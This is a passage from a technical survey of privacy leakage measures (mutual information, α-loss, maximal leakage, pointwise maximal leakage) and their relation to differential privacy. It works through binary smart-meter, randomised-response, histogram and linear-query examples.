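The simplest setting for comparing these adversaries is the binary model of Huang and colleagues, in which X and Y are each 0 or 1. In the smart-meter example, X might be whether the lights are on and Y whether anyone is home. First, let X be a fair coin flip and let Y equal X with probability 0.75.

An adversary who refines a belief assigns a probability to each value of Y and is scored by log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the true value. With no data, their best choice is 50% for each value, which gives a loss of 1 bit. After seeing the unaltered X, they assign 75% to the matching value. Their loss is then 0.415 bits when they are right and 2 bits when they are wrong, or 0.811 bits on average. The reduction of 0.189 bits is the mutual information between Y and X, written I(Y; X). For a general mechanism, the leakage under log-loss is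 I(Y; X̂).

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz prove that minimising this leakage under a distortion limit is a convex problem. A convex problem has no false minima for a solver to get stuck in, so standard software can find the best mechanism.

An adversary who has to act, like the burglar deciding whether to break in, needs a single guess. Their loss is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one (0-1 loss). They always guess the more likely value, and the leakage is the rise in their accuracy. For the unaltered coin, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

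Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2018), in *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, connect the two with a family of costs called α-loss. An adversary who gave probability p to the true value pays

(α/(α − 1)) · (1 − p^((α − 1)/α)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes log-loss (in natural logarithms). As α grows without limit, it becomes 1 − p, which is 0-1 loss for an adversary who commits to one value. In between, the adversary does best by exaggerating their belief, raising each probability to the power α and rescaling the results to sum to one. Someone who believes that Y = 1 with probability 75% should report 75% at α = 1, 90% at α = 2, and 100% in the limit.

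A designer may not know the adversary's cost function. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, give a reason to use mutual information in that case. They prove that if the cost never exceeds L in absolute value, the adversary's average gain is at most 2√2 · L · √I(Y; X̂), with I measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Low mutual information therefore limits the average gain of any adversary with a bounded cost, but the bound is loose. To guarantee from it that no adversary's accuracy rises by more than one percentage point, the designer would have to bring mutual information below about 0.00002 bits.

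### The best mechanism for a fair coin

Suppose that the mechanism sees only X and the adversary makes a single guess at Y. If the mechanism flips X with probability 0.25, the adversary's accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. Huang and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can lower the accuracy further at a distortion of 0.25. The lowest achievable accuracy at distortion D is 0.75 − D/2, so reducing it to 50% requires a distortion of 0.5, at which point X̂ is independent of X.

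The mechanism flips without knowing Y, so half of the distortion is wasted. Out of every 100 flips, about 75 occur where X and Y agree, and each turns a right guess by the adversary into a wrong one. The other 25 occur where X and Y differ, and each turns a wrong guess into a right one, so the adversary loses only about 50 right guesses overall.

A mechanism that also sees Y can flip X only when the two agree. They agree in 75% of cases, so flipping a third of those gives a distortion of 0.25. X̂ then matches Y half the time, whichever value Y has, so the adversary's accuracy is 50%. No mechanism can reach 50% with less distortion, because an adversary who always guesses that Y equals X̂ is right at least 0.75 − D of the time. X̂ still equals X in 75% of cases, as with blind flipping at the same distortion, but it reveals nothing about Y.

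This protection depends on the adversary not knowing X. Suppose a neighbour can see that the lights are on and also gets the meter's report. If the meter reports them as off, the neighbour knows that the mechanism flipped the value. It does this only when X and Y agree, so the neighbour can be certain that someone is home. This happens on one evening in eight. With the mechanism that does not use Y, someone who already knows X learns nothing more from X̂. Sankar and colleagues allow for such outside information, but the publisher needs to know how it relates to the data.

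### When one value is more common

Now suppose the lights are on in 75% of evenings, and Y still equals X with probability 0.75 whatever X is. Someone is then home on 62.5% of evenings, so an adversary with no data can always guess "home" and be right 62.5% of the time. Seeing the unaltered X raises this to 75%. No mechanism can push the adversary's accuracy below 62.5%, because the adversary can always ignore the release.

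A mechanism that uses only X needs a distortion of 0.25 to reach that floor, and one that also uses Y needs 0.125. Huang and colleagues show that infinitely many mechanisms that use only X are optimal at 0.25. The table compares three of them with releasing X unchanged.

| Mechanism | Distortion | Adversary's accuracy at guessing Y | I(Y; X̂), bits | I(X; X̂), bits | ε of the LDP guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
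| Release X unchanged | 0 | 75% | 0.143 | 0.811 | none |
| Flip every value with probability 1/4 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.029 | 0.143 | 1.1 |
| Flip only the ones, with probability 1/3 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.049 | 0.311 | none |
| Always release 1 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary who makes a single guess at Y does equally badly against all three altered versions, but their LDP guarantees differ widely. Flipping every value with probability 1/4 is Warner's randomised response, so ε is again ln 3, or about 1.1. Always releasing 1 gives the same output for both values, so ε is 0. If the mechanism flips only the ones, a 0 never becomes a 1, so an output of 1 proves that X = 1, which no finite ε allows.

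That proof does not affect the adversary's accuracy because it is about X, and the adversary is guessing Y. Knowing for certain that the lights are on leaves them only 75% sure that someone is home, which they would have guessed anyway. An output of 0 leaves them at 50%, where "home" is still as good a guess as "not home". They can therefore guess "home" whatever the output, with the same accuracy as they had without data.

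Best-guess accuracy measures how often an adversary with a known prior correctly guesses one chosen secret, whereas LDP limits how much any output can shift anyone's odds about X itself. If the household cares only whether a burglar's single guess is right, the three altered versions are equally good. If it minds people knowing about the lights, flipping only the ones is a poor choice, since half of all reports prove that the lights were on. It is also a poor choice if the burglar will act only when fairly sure, because on the evenings with those reports the burglar is exactly as sure as the raw data would have made them. Unlike accuracy, mutual information reflects such changes in belief, so it is above zero for both flipping mechanisms.

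### Measuring usefulness in bits

Always releasing 1 is an optimal mechanism, even though a constant is useless to the recipient, because the distortion measure counts only how often X̂ differs from X. The lights are on 75% of the time, so a constant 1 is right that often.

The privacy funnel of Makhdoumi and colleagues avoids this by measuring usefulness as mutual information too:

minimise I(Y; X̂), subject to I(X; X̂) ≥ R.

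A constant output carries no information about X, so it fails for any R above zero. If the recipient needs 0.3 bits about X, flipping only the 1s, each with probability 1/3, meets this requirement, but flipping every value with probability 1/4 does not. One weakness of the funnel is that it treats every bit about X as equally useful, even if the recipient has no use for it.

The name plays on the information bottleneck, an older technique that solves the opposite problem by compressing X as far as possible while keeping what it reveals about Y. The funnel is harder to solve than the version with a distortion limit because the new constraint makes the problem non-convex. Makhdoumi and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that starts by releasing X unchanged. At each step, it merges the two output values whose merger reduces the leakage most, as long as enough information about X remains. The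 result is a coarser version of the data with no randomness.

They tried this on a sample from the 1994 US census. The publisher wanted to release age, gender and education without revealing age or whether income was above $50,000. Because age was to be both released and protected, the publisher had to give up some accuracy about it. They also ran a version of the algorithm that looks for harmful mergers, to see how much a careless mechanism could leak at the same level of usefulness. The two versions give a rough range for the leakage at each level of usefulness. The true range may be wider, because neither version is guaranteed to find the extreme.

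Sometimes a mechanism can be useful without leaking anything about Y. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls this perfect privacy and studies when it is possible. A meter that reports only the fridge compressor achieves it if the compressor is unrelated to occupancy. If X is a single yes-or-no value related to Y, no mechanism that sees only X can achieve it, because anything X̂ reveals about X also reveals something about Y. The fair-coin mechanism that flips only where X and Y agree can achieve it because it also sees Y.

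### Guessing anything about the data

All these measures require the designer to say what Y is. The adversary may want something the designer didn't think of, or something whose relation to X is too complicated to write down. For example, keystroke timings give clues to a person's password, but nobody knows the exact distribution of passwords given timings.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore consider every secret U that is related to X̂ only through X. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest possible value, over all such secrets, of this ratio:

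Pr[guessing U correctly after seeing X̂] / Pr[guessing U correctly without X̂].

If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the output multiplies anyone's chance of guessing any secret by at most 2^ℓ.

Searching through every possible secret sounds hopeless, but Issa and colleagues prove that the answer has a simple form. For each output, take the highest probability that any value of X gives it. Add these probabilities up and take the logarithm:

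L(X → X̂) = log Σ_x̂ max_x Pr[X̂ = x̂ | X = x].

For a mechanism that flips a yes-or-no value with probability p ≤ 1/2, the sum is 2(1 − p). At p = 0.25 the sum is 1.5, so some secret becomes 1.5 times as easy to guess.

Suppose that the secret in the household whose lights are on in 75% of evenings is which room is lit. The kitchen, the living room and the bedroom are equally likely, and on the remaining evenings the house is dark. Each of the four possibilities has a probability of 25%, so an adversary with no data is right 25% of the time. An adversary who sees the altered report can guess "kitchen" after a 1 and "dark" after a 0, and be right 37.5% of the time. The report didn't help the burglar guess whether anyone was home, but it makes this guess 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If the mechanism instead flips each 1 with probability 1/3 and never flips a 0, the factor is 2/3 + 1, or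 about 1.67.

The formula depends on which values of X are possible but not on their probabilities. Maximal leakage is therefore a nearly context-free guarantee, and it holds even if the adversary has an unexpected prior. Issa and colleagues prove that the formula also stays the same if the adversary chooses the secret after seeing the output, makes several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or maximises some other gain. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) develops a related measure for an adversary who keeps guessing until they are right. If a data holder releases two outputs that the mechanism generates independently from the same X, their combined maximal leakage is at most the sum of their individual leakages, as with ε in differential privacy.

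Mutual information can be badly misleading about such an adversary. Issa and colleagues give an example, due to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two systems leak information about a random 64-bit key. The first publishes the whole key if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the first nine bits of the key. The first is riskier, because it gives an adversary at least a one in eight chance of getting the key, compared with one in 2^55 for the second. Yet its mutual information is lower, at 8.2 bits compared with 9. Maximal leakage ranks the two correctly, at 61 bits for the first and 9 bits for the second.

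The choice of measure also affects how a designer should treat a long record. Suppose the record is a sequence of fair coin flips and a quarter of the entries may be changed. Adding the same noise to each entry separately leaks at least 0.585 bits per entry, measured by maximal leakage. Releasing the nearest sequence from a well-chosen list, much as the publisher does in the scheme of Sankar and colleagues, can bring this close to 0.189 bits. Measured by mutual information, adding noise to each entry already achieves 0.189 bits, so a designer using that measure would see no reason to choose a more elaborate method.

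*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) points out that maximal leakage is still an average over outputs, so a mechanism can have low maximal leakage even if a rare output reveals everything.

### Each guarantee has its own best mechanism

The disagreement with LDP arises even for the best mechanism, so it does not depend on a contrived choice among equally good ones. Liao and colleagues found the best mechanism when X is itself the secret, X = 1 with probability 0.4, and the distortion limit is 0.2. As α grows, this mechanism flips fewer of the zeros and closer to half of the ones. The table shows the best mechanism by each of three standards.

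| Best by | Share of ones flipped | Share of zeros flipped | I(X; X̂), bits | Factor from maximal leakage | ε of the LDP guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDP | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.268 | 1.60 | 1.39 |
| Mutual information | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.249 | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| Maximal leakage | 1/2 | 0 | 0.322 | 1.50 | none |

An adversary who makes a single guess at X is right 80% of the time against all three designs. The designs that use mutual information and maximal leakage mostly flip ones, the rarer value. The maximal leakage design flips only ones, so an output of 1 proves that X = 1. This is allowed under maximal leakage because the measure weights a revealing output by how often it appears, and ones are half as common in the output as in X. LDP gives a revealing output full weight even if it is rare.

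If the recipient needs a limit on every error, not just the average error, the best mechanism may use no randomness. Liao and colleagues consider nine yes-or-no records and require the number of ones in the released data to be within two of the true number. Measured by maximal leakage, an optimal mechanism releases a dataset with two ones if the true number is between 0 and 4, and a dataset with seven ones if it is between 5 and 9. This mechanism leaks one bit. It fails differential privacy for every finite ε, because changing one record can move the true number from 4 to 5, which always changes the output. Laplace noise would satisfy differential privacy but could not guarantee the error limit, because it can produce errors of any size.

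For a single person's value, LDP is a stricter standard than maximal leakage. Issa and colleagues show that a mechanism with LDP parameter ε has a maximal leakage of at most ε, measured in natural logarithms, so it also limits every guessing adversary. Ordinary differential privacy with a trusted curator does not guarantee this, because it limits the effect of one record and the adversary may learn from many records.

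Suppose a flu has infected either all 100 residents of a boarding school or none of them, with equal probability. The school publishes the number of cases with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which is a strong guarantee by the standards of real deployments. The noise has a scale of 10, so a reader can tell whether the true count is 0 or 100, and therefore whether each resident was infected, with 99.7% accuracy. Changing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 1.11, but here all 100 records change together, so the combined factor can reach e^10, or about 22,000.

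As with Rick and the smoking study, this is not a breach under differential privacy, because leaving out one person's record would hardly have changed the output. But the leakage is high when measured by mutual information, because the reader has learned almost everything there was to learn about each resident's health. Differential privacy has the practical advantage of needing no prior, as du Pin Calmon and Fawaz acknowledge. However, they use a more elaborate version of this example to prove that for any ε above zero and any number of bits, there is a data distribution for which an ε-differentially private release leaks more than that many bits.

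## Leakage of each single output, and its exact relation to differential privacy

Suppose a million people each have a random 20-bit code. A mechanism publishes each person's code in full with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise publishes a blank. The mutual information between code and output is only 0.02 bits per person, but the mechanism reveals the full codes of about 1,000 people.

The local version of (ε, δ)-differential privacy also permits this mechanism. For any two codes, the probabilities of any set of outputs differ by at most 0.001, so the mechanism satisfies (0, 0.001)-LDP, where 0 is the best possible ε. The usual rule that δ should be well below one divided by the number of people would forbid it.

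Maximal leakage indicates more risk, at about 10 bits. But if the mechanism publishes each code with probability one in a million, maximal leakage falls to about 1 bit, the same as for a mechanism that reveals one bit of everybody's code. In a population of a billion, the first mechanism would still publish the full codes of about 1,000 people.

Saeidian and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring leakage for each output separately. Their measure, pointwise maximal leakage (PML), is 20 bits for an output that shows a code and zero for a blank, no matter how rare either output is.

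### One game for every adversary

PML is defined through a game in which an adversary who knows the data distribution and the mechanism sees an output x̂ and makes a guess w. If the true value is x, the adversary gains g(x, w), which is never negative. For example, an adversary with three attempts at a password gains 1 if the password is on their list of three guesses. An adversary trying to locate someone gains more the closer the guess is to the true location. In a membership inference attack, the adversary gains 1 for correctly guessing whether Alice is in the database.

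For each gain function g, the leakage is the logarithm of the adversary's best expected gain after seeing x̂, divided by their best expected gain without it. PML is the largest value that any g can produce:

ℓ(X → x̂) = log max_g ( max_w E[g(X, w) | X̂ = x̂] / max_w E[g(X, w)] ).

Let R be the largest factor by which x̂ raises the probability of any value of X. After the adversary sees x̂, each value's weight in the expected gain grows by a factor of at most R, so no guess can have an expected gain more than R times what it was before. The ratio therefore can't exceed R for any gain function.

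One gain function reaches R exactly. Suppose a bookmaker pays 1/Pr[X = x] for correctly naming x. Without the output, every bet has an expected gain of 1. After the output, a bet on x has an expected gain of Pr[X = x | X̂ = x̂] / Pr[X = x], and the best bet has an expected gain of R. By Bayes' rule, this gives

ℓ(X → x̂) = log max_x ( Pr[X̂ = x̂ | X = x] / Pr[X̂ = x̂] ).

Saeidian and colleagues prove that the game of guessing any secret related to the data, which Issa and colleagues used for maximal leakage, gives the same formula. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the average of the factor R over all outputs.

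The table applies the formula to the household whose lights are on in 75% of evenings. From here on, leakages are in natural logarithms so they can be compared with ε in differential privacy.

| Mechanism | Factor R if the output is "off" | Factor R if the output is "on" | Largest PML | ε of the LDP guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release X unchanged | 4 | 1.33 | 1.39 | none |
| Flip every value with probability 1/4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
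| Flip only "on", with probability 1/3 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.69 | none |

The last mechanism has no finite LDP parameter because an output of "on" proves that the lights were on. But the PML of that output is only ln 1.33, or 0.29, because the adversary was already 75% sure they were on. When an output reveals a value with certainty, its PML is higher the rarer that value is. This makes PML context-aware, unlike maximal leakage.

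### Every output, or nearly every output

A mechanism satisfies ε-PML for a given data distribution if no output has a PML above ε. It satisfies (ε, δ)-PML if the outputs whose PML exceeds ε have a total probability of at most δ. The code mechanism satisfies (0, 0.001)-PML, so this looser version permits the same exposures as (0, 0.001)-LDP. The mechanism satisfies ε-PML only if ε is at least 13.9 (20 bits).

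Further processing can also break the looser version. In an example from Saeidian and colleagues, X has four equally likely values and the mechanism has four outputs. Two rare outputs, each with probability 1/12, identify X completely and have a factor of 4. Two common outputs, each with probability 5/12, have a factor of 1.2. The mechanism therefore satisfies (ln 1.2, 1/6)-PML. Merging each rare output with a common one leaves two outputs, both with a factor of 1.33. This is above 1.2, so the guarantee fails for every output, even though merging only destroyed information and reduced the worst leakage from a factor of 4 to 1.33.

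To fix this, Saeidian and colleagues bound the leakage of every event with probability at least δ, whatever processing produces the event. They call this "event maximal leakage". In the example, with δ = 1/6, the bound is ln 2.4, and it still holds after any merging. Plain ε-PML doesn't need this fix, because further processing never raises its worst-case leakage.

Composition needs more care than in differential privacy, because the PML of two reports together can exceed the sum of their separate PMLs. Suppose a survey asks which of four equally popular parties someone supports, and their device names one of the three parties they don't support, chosen at random. The report rules out one party and raises the probability of each of the others from 1/4 to 1/3, so the PML is ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the device makes a second, independent report and names a different party, the two remaining parties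 each have probability 1/2, double the original 1/4. The PML is then ln 2, or 0.69, which is more than twice 0.29.

The leakages do add up if the designer recalculates the distribution after each release. Once the first report has narrowed the possibilities to three parties, the second raises a probability from 1/3 to 1/2, which leaks ln(3/2). Adding the first report's ln(4/3) gives exactly ln 2. Saeidian and colleagues prove that ε₁ and ε₂ add even if the second mechanism depends on the first output, but ε₂ has to hold for the distribution as updated by the first output, whatever that output is. A data holder therefore can't simply add figures that separate teams calculated from the original distribution.

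### Which facts stay hidden

An ε-PML guarantee also prevents an output from revealing with certainty any fact whose min-entropy is above ε. If an adversary who knows the data distribution can guess a fact with probability at best p before seeing the output, the fact's min-entropy is ln(1/p). An output with PML of at most ε can raise the probability of a correct guess to at most e^ε · p, which is less than 1 when ln(1/p) is above ε.

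*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) extends this to adversaries with wrong beliefs. An adversary can become certain of a fact only if the output rules out every value of the data that contradicts it. The values an output rules out depend on the mechanism, not on anyone's beliefs. So if an adversary who knows the true distribution can't become certain, neither can anyone else who initially considered all the same values possible.

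The theorem gives designers a way to choose ε, which differential privacy does not provide. They can decide which facts must stay secret even from someone who knows the population well, then set ε below the min-entropy of those facts. For example, if up to 70% of a population are women and nobody's gender should become certain, ε must be below ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

Some questions then need no noise. Suppose each of the 200 people in a database independently has a probability between 30% and 70% of being a woman. An analyst asks whether the database contains more than 20 women, and the curator answers truthfully. The answer will almost certainly be "yes", and the PML of that answer is less than one ten-billionth. Answering exactly violates differential privacy at any finite ε, since changing one record could take the count from 21 to 20. Strictly, it also violates ε-PML for any reasonable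 ε, because the answer "no" would have a PML above 23. But "no" has a probability below one in ten billion, so the curator can rely on (ε, δ)-PML with a tiny δ.

Dwork and Moni Naor argued that no useful mechanism can prevent every inference about a person. For example, anyone who knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can learn her height from a published average. Differential privacy therefore limits only the inferences that depend on a person's own record. Saeidian and colleagues instead allow the release of facts that a well-informed analyst could have predicted, such as the average over a large population, and protect facts that nobody could have predicted.

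The weakness is that "disclosure" here means complete certainty, as they acknowledge. At ε = 0.35, an output could raise the probability that a person is a woman from 70% to 99.3% without counting as a disclosure. The limit of e^ε · p holds only for an adversary whose prior is the true distribution, so the beliefs of an adversary with a different prior might shift even more.

### Differential privacy as the worst case

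Saeidian and colleagues prove that a mechanism is ε-differentially private if and only if, for every distribution in which the records are independent, the PML of every output about each record is at most ε.

Differential privacy implies the bound because the other records are independent of the one in question. For one person's record, the PML compares the output's probability given the record value that makes it most likely with its overall probability. The overall probability is an average over the record's possible values, so it is at least the probability given the value that makes the output least likely. Changing the record's value doesn't change the distribution of the other records, so differential privacy limits the ratio between the output's highest and lowest probabilities to e^ε.

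For the other direction, suppose two datasets differ in one record, and some output is e^ε times as likely under the first as under the second. Choose a distribution in which everyone's record almost certainly has its value from the second dataset. The output's overall probability is then close to its probability under the second dataset, and its PML about the differing record is close to ε.

No distribution reaches the limit ε unless ε is zero. PML about a record comes close to ε only if the value that makes the output most likely was very improbable beforehand. In this sense, differential privacy is the worst case of a context-aware measure. Similarly, Issa and colleagues proved that a mechanism satisfies local differential privacy (LDP) with parameter ε exactly when it satisfies ε-PML under every distribution of a single person's value.

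In typical cases, the largest PML can be well below the worst case, ε. For randomised response with ε = ln 3, or 1.10, it is 0.41 if half of the respondents have the sensitive trait, 0.92 if a tenth have it, and 1.08 if a hundredth have it.

A general formula gives these figures. Suppose that every value of a record has a probability of at least α. When the record has the value that makes an output most likely, every other value makes that output at least e^(−ε) times as likely. The overall probability of the output is therefore at least α + (1 − α)e^(−ε) times its highest probability, so

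PML ≤ −ln(α + (1 − α)e^(−ε)).

Saeidian and colleagues state this for LDP and show that randomised response attains it. The same argument covers ordinary differential privacy when the records are independent. Correlated records can leak far more, as the flu example showed.

### Laplace noise when no class is rare

To test what this saves, suppose a curator publishes a histogram of the number of people in each of eight bins, with Laplace noise of scale 1 added to each count. The total number of people is public, so changing one record moves one person to another bin and changes two counts by 1 each. The sensitivity is therefore 2, and the release is differentially private with ε = 2.

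Saeidian, Yavuzyılmaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication*, assume that the records are independent and that each person has a probability of at least α of being in each bin. For noise of scale 1, they prove that the PML about any person is at most

−ln(α + (1 − α)e^(−2)).

The bound is 1.72 for α = 0.05 and 1.41 for α = 0.125, which is the largest α possible with eight bins because it makes them all equally likely. As α approaches zero, the bound approaches 2. The formula is the general one with ε = 2, and the new result is that some output reaches the bound whenever a bin's probability is exactly α. Treating the histogram as seven separate counts and adding their leakages would give a bound of about 6.2 for α = 0.125.

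A curator can use the difference to add less noise. The table gives the noise scale needed to keep leakage below a target.

| Target | Scale for differential privacy | Scale for PML, α = 0.05 | Scale for PML, α = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 18.9 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.83 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Under a strict target, the noise falls by a fraction of about α, which is at most an eighth with eight bins and about 1% with 100. In experiments on 1,000 records spread evenly over the bins, Saeidian and colleagues found that histograms with noise set by PML were always more accurate than those with noise set by differential privacy, and the gap was widest at small ε. They add that the improvement matters only when there are few bins.

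Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering (2026), in *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries*, extend the analysis to any set of questions whose answers are weighted sums of the class counts. Each class contributes a list of weights, one for each question. Let Δ(i, j) be the sum of the absolute differences between the lists for classes i and j, divided by the noise scale. Differential privacy uses only the largest of these distances, which is its ε. With k classes, each with a probability of at least α, Zhao and colleagues prove that

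PML ≤ max over j and j′ of −ln( α·Σᵢ e^(−Δ(i, j)) + (1 − kα)·e^(−Δ(j, j′)) ).

The least favourable distribution gives every class the minimum probability α and puts all the remaining probability on the class furthest from the person's own. Classes that are close together make the sum larger and the bound smaller. Zhao and colleagues also give a tighter bound that takes longer to compute. The last term of its printed formula appears to be a misprint, because it would make the leakage fall to zero when α does, and their supporting lemma has a different term.

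One test case divides eight classes into two halves, and each half into two pairs. The questions cover the total, the difference between the halves, the difference between the pairs in each half, and the difference within each pair. At noise scale 1, the distance between two classes is 2 if they are in the same pair, 4 if they are in the same half but different pairs, and 6 if they are in different halves. The ε of differential privacy is the largest of these distances, 6. The table compares three limits on PML for this case.

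| α | Limit for any release, even without noise | Limit from ε = 6 and α | Limit from Zhao and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.80 |
| 0.125 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.91 |

All three limits are well below 6. But the bound with noise is only slightly below the limit without noise, so most of the apparent improvement over differential privacy comes from the assumption about α rather than the noise.

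### Large values of ε, and rare classes

Even without noise, leakage can't exceed ln(1/α), because every probability starts at α or more and an output can't raise it above 1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a differential privacy guarantee with ε of ln(1/α) or more is vacuous in PML terms. For example, if every class has a probability of at least 5%, publishing everyone's class would leak no more than an ε of 3 or more allows.

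This is true when ε is read as a limit on PML, but ε and α together still give a slightly lower limit. At α = 0.05 and ε = 3, the general formula gives 2.33. At ε = 6 it gives 2.95, so the guarantee adds almost nothing to what α implies. On the same reading, the ε of 16 for new words typed on Apple devices adds a limit only for values with a probability below one in nine million. Some typed words are that rare, so the guarantee still protects some people.

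The same limit is why the noise that PML requires falls to zero as the leakage target approaches ln(1/α). A curator who sets the target at ln(1/α) allows an adversary to become certain of anyone's class.

The assumption most weakens protection for people in rare classes, who may need it most. If one of the eight bins is a disease that affects one person in 1,000, α can't exceed 0.001. At noise scale 1, the bound is 1.99, which is almost no improvement over differential privacy. If the curator wrongly assumes that all eight bins are equally likely and aims for a leakage of 2, the noise scale falls to 0.45. An output could then multiply an adversary's estimate of the probability that someone has the disease by 78, although the target allowed a factor of only 7.4.

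The assumption also applies to each person separately. If an adversary knows enough about a neighbour to put the probability of one bin at 0.1%, then α is at most 0.001 for that neighbour, however common the bin is in the population. Estimating the probabilities from samples also introduces errors.

### Guarantees for a whole family of distributions

*Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, September 2026) turns the lower limit on probabilities into a privacy guarantee for the setting where each person's device randomises their value. A mechanism satisfies c-interior ε-PML if its PML is at most ε under every distribution that gives each value a probability of at least c. For continuous data, c is a lower limit on the density. Setting c = 0 gives LDP, and raising c gradually relaxes it.

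The guarantee covers mechanisms that offer no protection under LDP. The device that names a party its owner doesn't support has no finite LDP parameter, and neither does a device that reports the true answer. If each of the four parties has at least 10% support (c = 0.1), c-interior PML gives the first device an ε of ln(1/(3c)) = 1.20 and the second an ε of 2.30.

Grosse and colleagues prove that with k possible values and ε below ln(1/(ck)), every mechanism that satisfies c-interior PML also satisfies LDP with a larger parameter. For example, with four values, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the LDP parameter is at most 1.07.

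Their main results concern how much data an analyst needs. Suppose the analyst wants to tell which of two populations a group of respondents comes from. Randomising the answers makes the populations look more alike. Grosse and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two sets of reports is at most η times the distance between the original populations, where

η = min( 1, (e^ε − 1) / (1 + e^ε(1 − ck)) ).

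They also prove that the number of respondents needed grows in proportion to 1/η². The table shows this for four parties and ε = 1, leaving out constant factors.

| Minimum support for each party, c | η | Increase in respondents needed, 1/η² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDP) | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

If each party has at least 20% support, the analyst needs at most a constant factor more respondents than without privacy. The paper has a similar result for estimating averages. Under some technical conditions and for large enough ε, the error shrinks with the number of respondents at the same rate as without privacy.

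The privacy is free because the guarantee has become loose enough to allow a mechanism with no randomness. The device can put the four parties into two pairs and report truthfully which pair contains its owner's party. Each pair has at least 40% support, so the PML is at most ln 2.5, or 0.92, which is within the target of 1. The analyst gets one exact bit from every respondent, and anyone who sees a report can rule out two parties with certainty. Under LDP with the same ε, a report could shift the odds between any two parties by a factor of at most 2.7.

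## What happens when the assumed distribution is wrong

A device that truthfully reports which pair of parties contains its owner's choice keeps leakage low only if every party has enough support. Suppose instead that two parties with 1% support each form a pair. A report naming that pair raises the probability that the owner supports a given one of them from 1% to 50%. The possibility of such failures is the main reason to prefer context-free guarantees. The argument for them has three premises:

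1. A data holder can't know what adversaries already know.
2. A guarantee that relies on an assumed distribution can fail if the distribution is wrong.
3. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the data costs an acceptable amount of accuracy.

A wrong distribution can break a privacy guarantee, but how badly depends on the mechanism. The claims about adversaries and about cost need more qualification.

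### What adversaries already know

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful mechanism can achieve this goal.

Their proof uses the published statistic like an encryption key. Suppose a mechanism publishes a statistic w that nobody could have predicted, and an adversary wants to know a secret number y about someone. A person who has seen the data gives the adversary the sum y + w as a hint. The hint is useless by itself because w could be almost anything, but once the mechanism publishes w, the adversary can subtract it to get y. In the Terry Gross example, the hint is the comparison with the average Lithuanian woman, and the published average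 plays the role of w.

Adding noise to the statistics doesn't prevent this. The hint can include an error-correcting code, which lets the adversary recover the exact key from an approximate one. The main condition is that the statistics must be hard to predict. If the adversary learns them exactly, their min-entropy must be at least three times the secret's length in bits, plus a margin.

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". They conclude that any definition of privacy has to deal with outside knowledge. Differential privacy does so by limiting only what a person's own record adds to what an adversary can learn. Terry Gross's height leaks even if she isn't in the database, and Rick's insurance premium would have risen even if he had stayed out of the smoking study.

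Saeidian and colleagues, by contrast, don't count the release of predictable facts as a breach. Anyone who knows the distribution can already predict an average over a large population, so they could have decoded the hint without the release. Likewise, an insurer who knew the population well could have raised Rick's premium without the study.

But real insurers learn such things from studies, and Rick pays more as a result. Neither definition covers this harm. Differential privacy excludes it because Rick's record didn't cause it, and pointwise maximal leakage (PML) excludes it because an expert could have predicted it. Not knowing what adversaries know is therefore not enough reason for a data holder to choose one approach over the other. The two definitions differ when other people's records reveal something specific about one person.

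### No protection under every distribution

A designer can check differential privacy without knowing the data distribution. What the guarantee implies about an adversary's beliefs does depend on the distribution, and no useful mechanism can limit changes in belief under all of them. Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, restate this result, which they had published in 2011 as the "no free lunch" theorem. They prove that protecting each person's record at level ε under every distribution is equivalent to requiring

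Pr[M(D₁) = ω] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) = ω]

for every output ω and every two databases D₁ and D₂, even if they differ in every record. The reason is that some distribution makes the database D₁ if Bob is ill and D₂ if he is well. Hiding Bob's health then means hiding which database is the real one.

Under this requirement, an analyst can learn almost nothing from the output. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and an analyst believes that either all or none of them have a disease, with equal probability. With ε = 1, no output could make the analyst more than 73% sure which is true. A Laplace mechanism would have to add noise of scale 10,000 to a count between 0 and 10,000.

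Differential privacy is useful because it guarantees less than this. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that it limits changes in an adversary's odds to a factor of e^ε when people's records are independent. If the designer allows for even one distribution with dependent records, some differentially private mechanisms exceed that limit. The equivalence with PML also requires independence.

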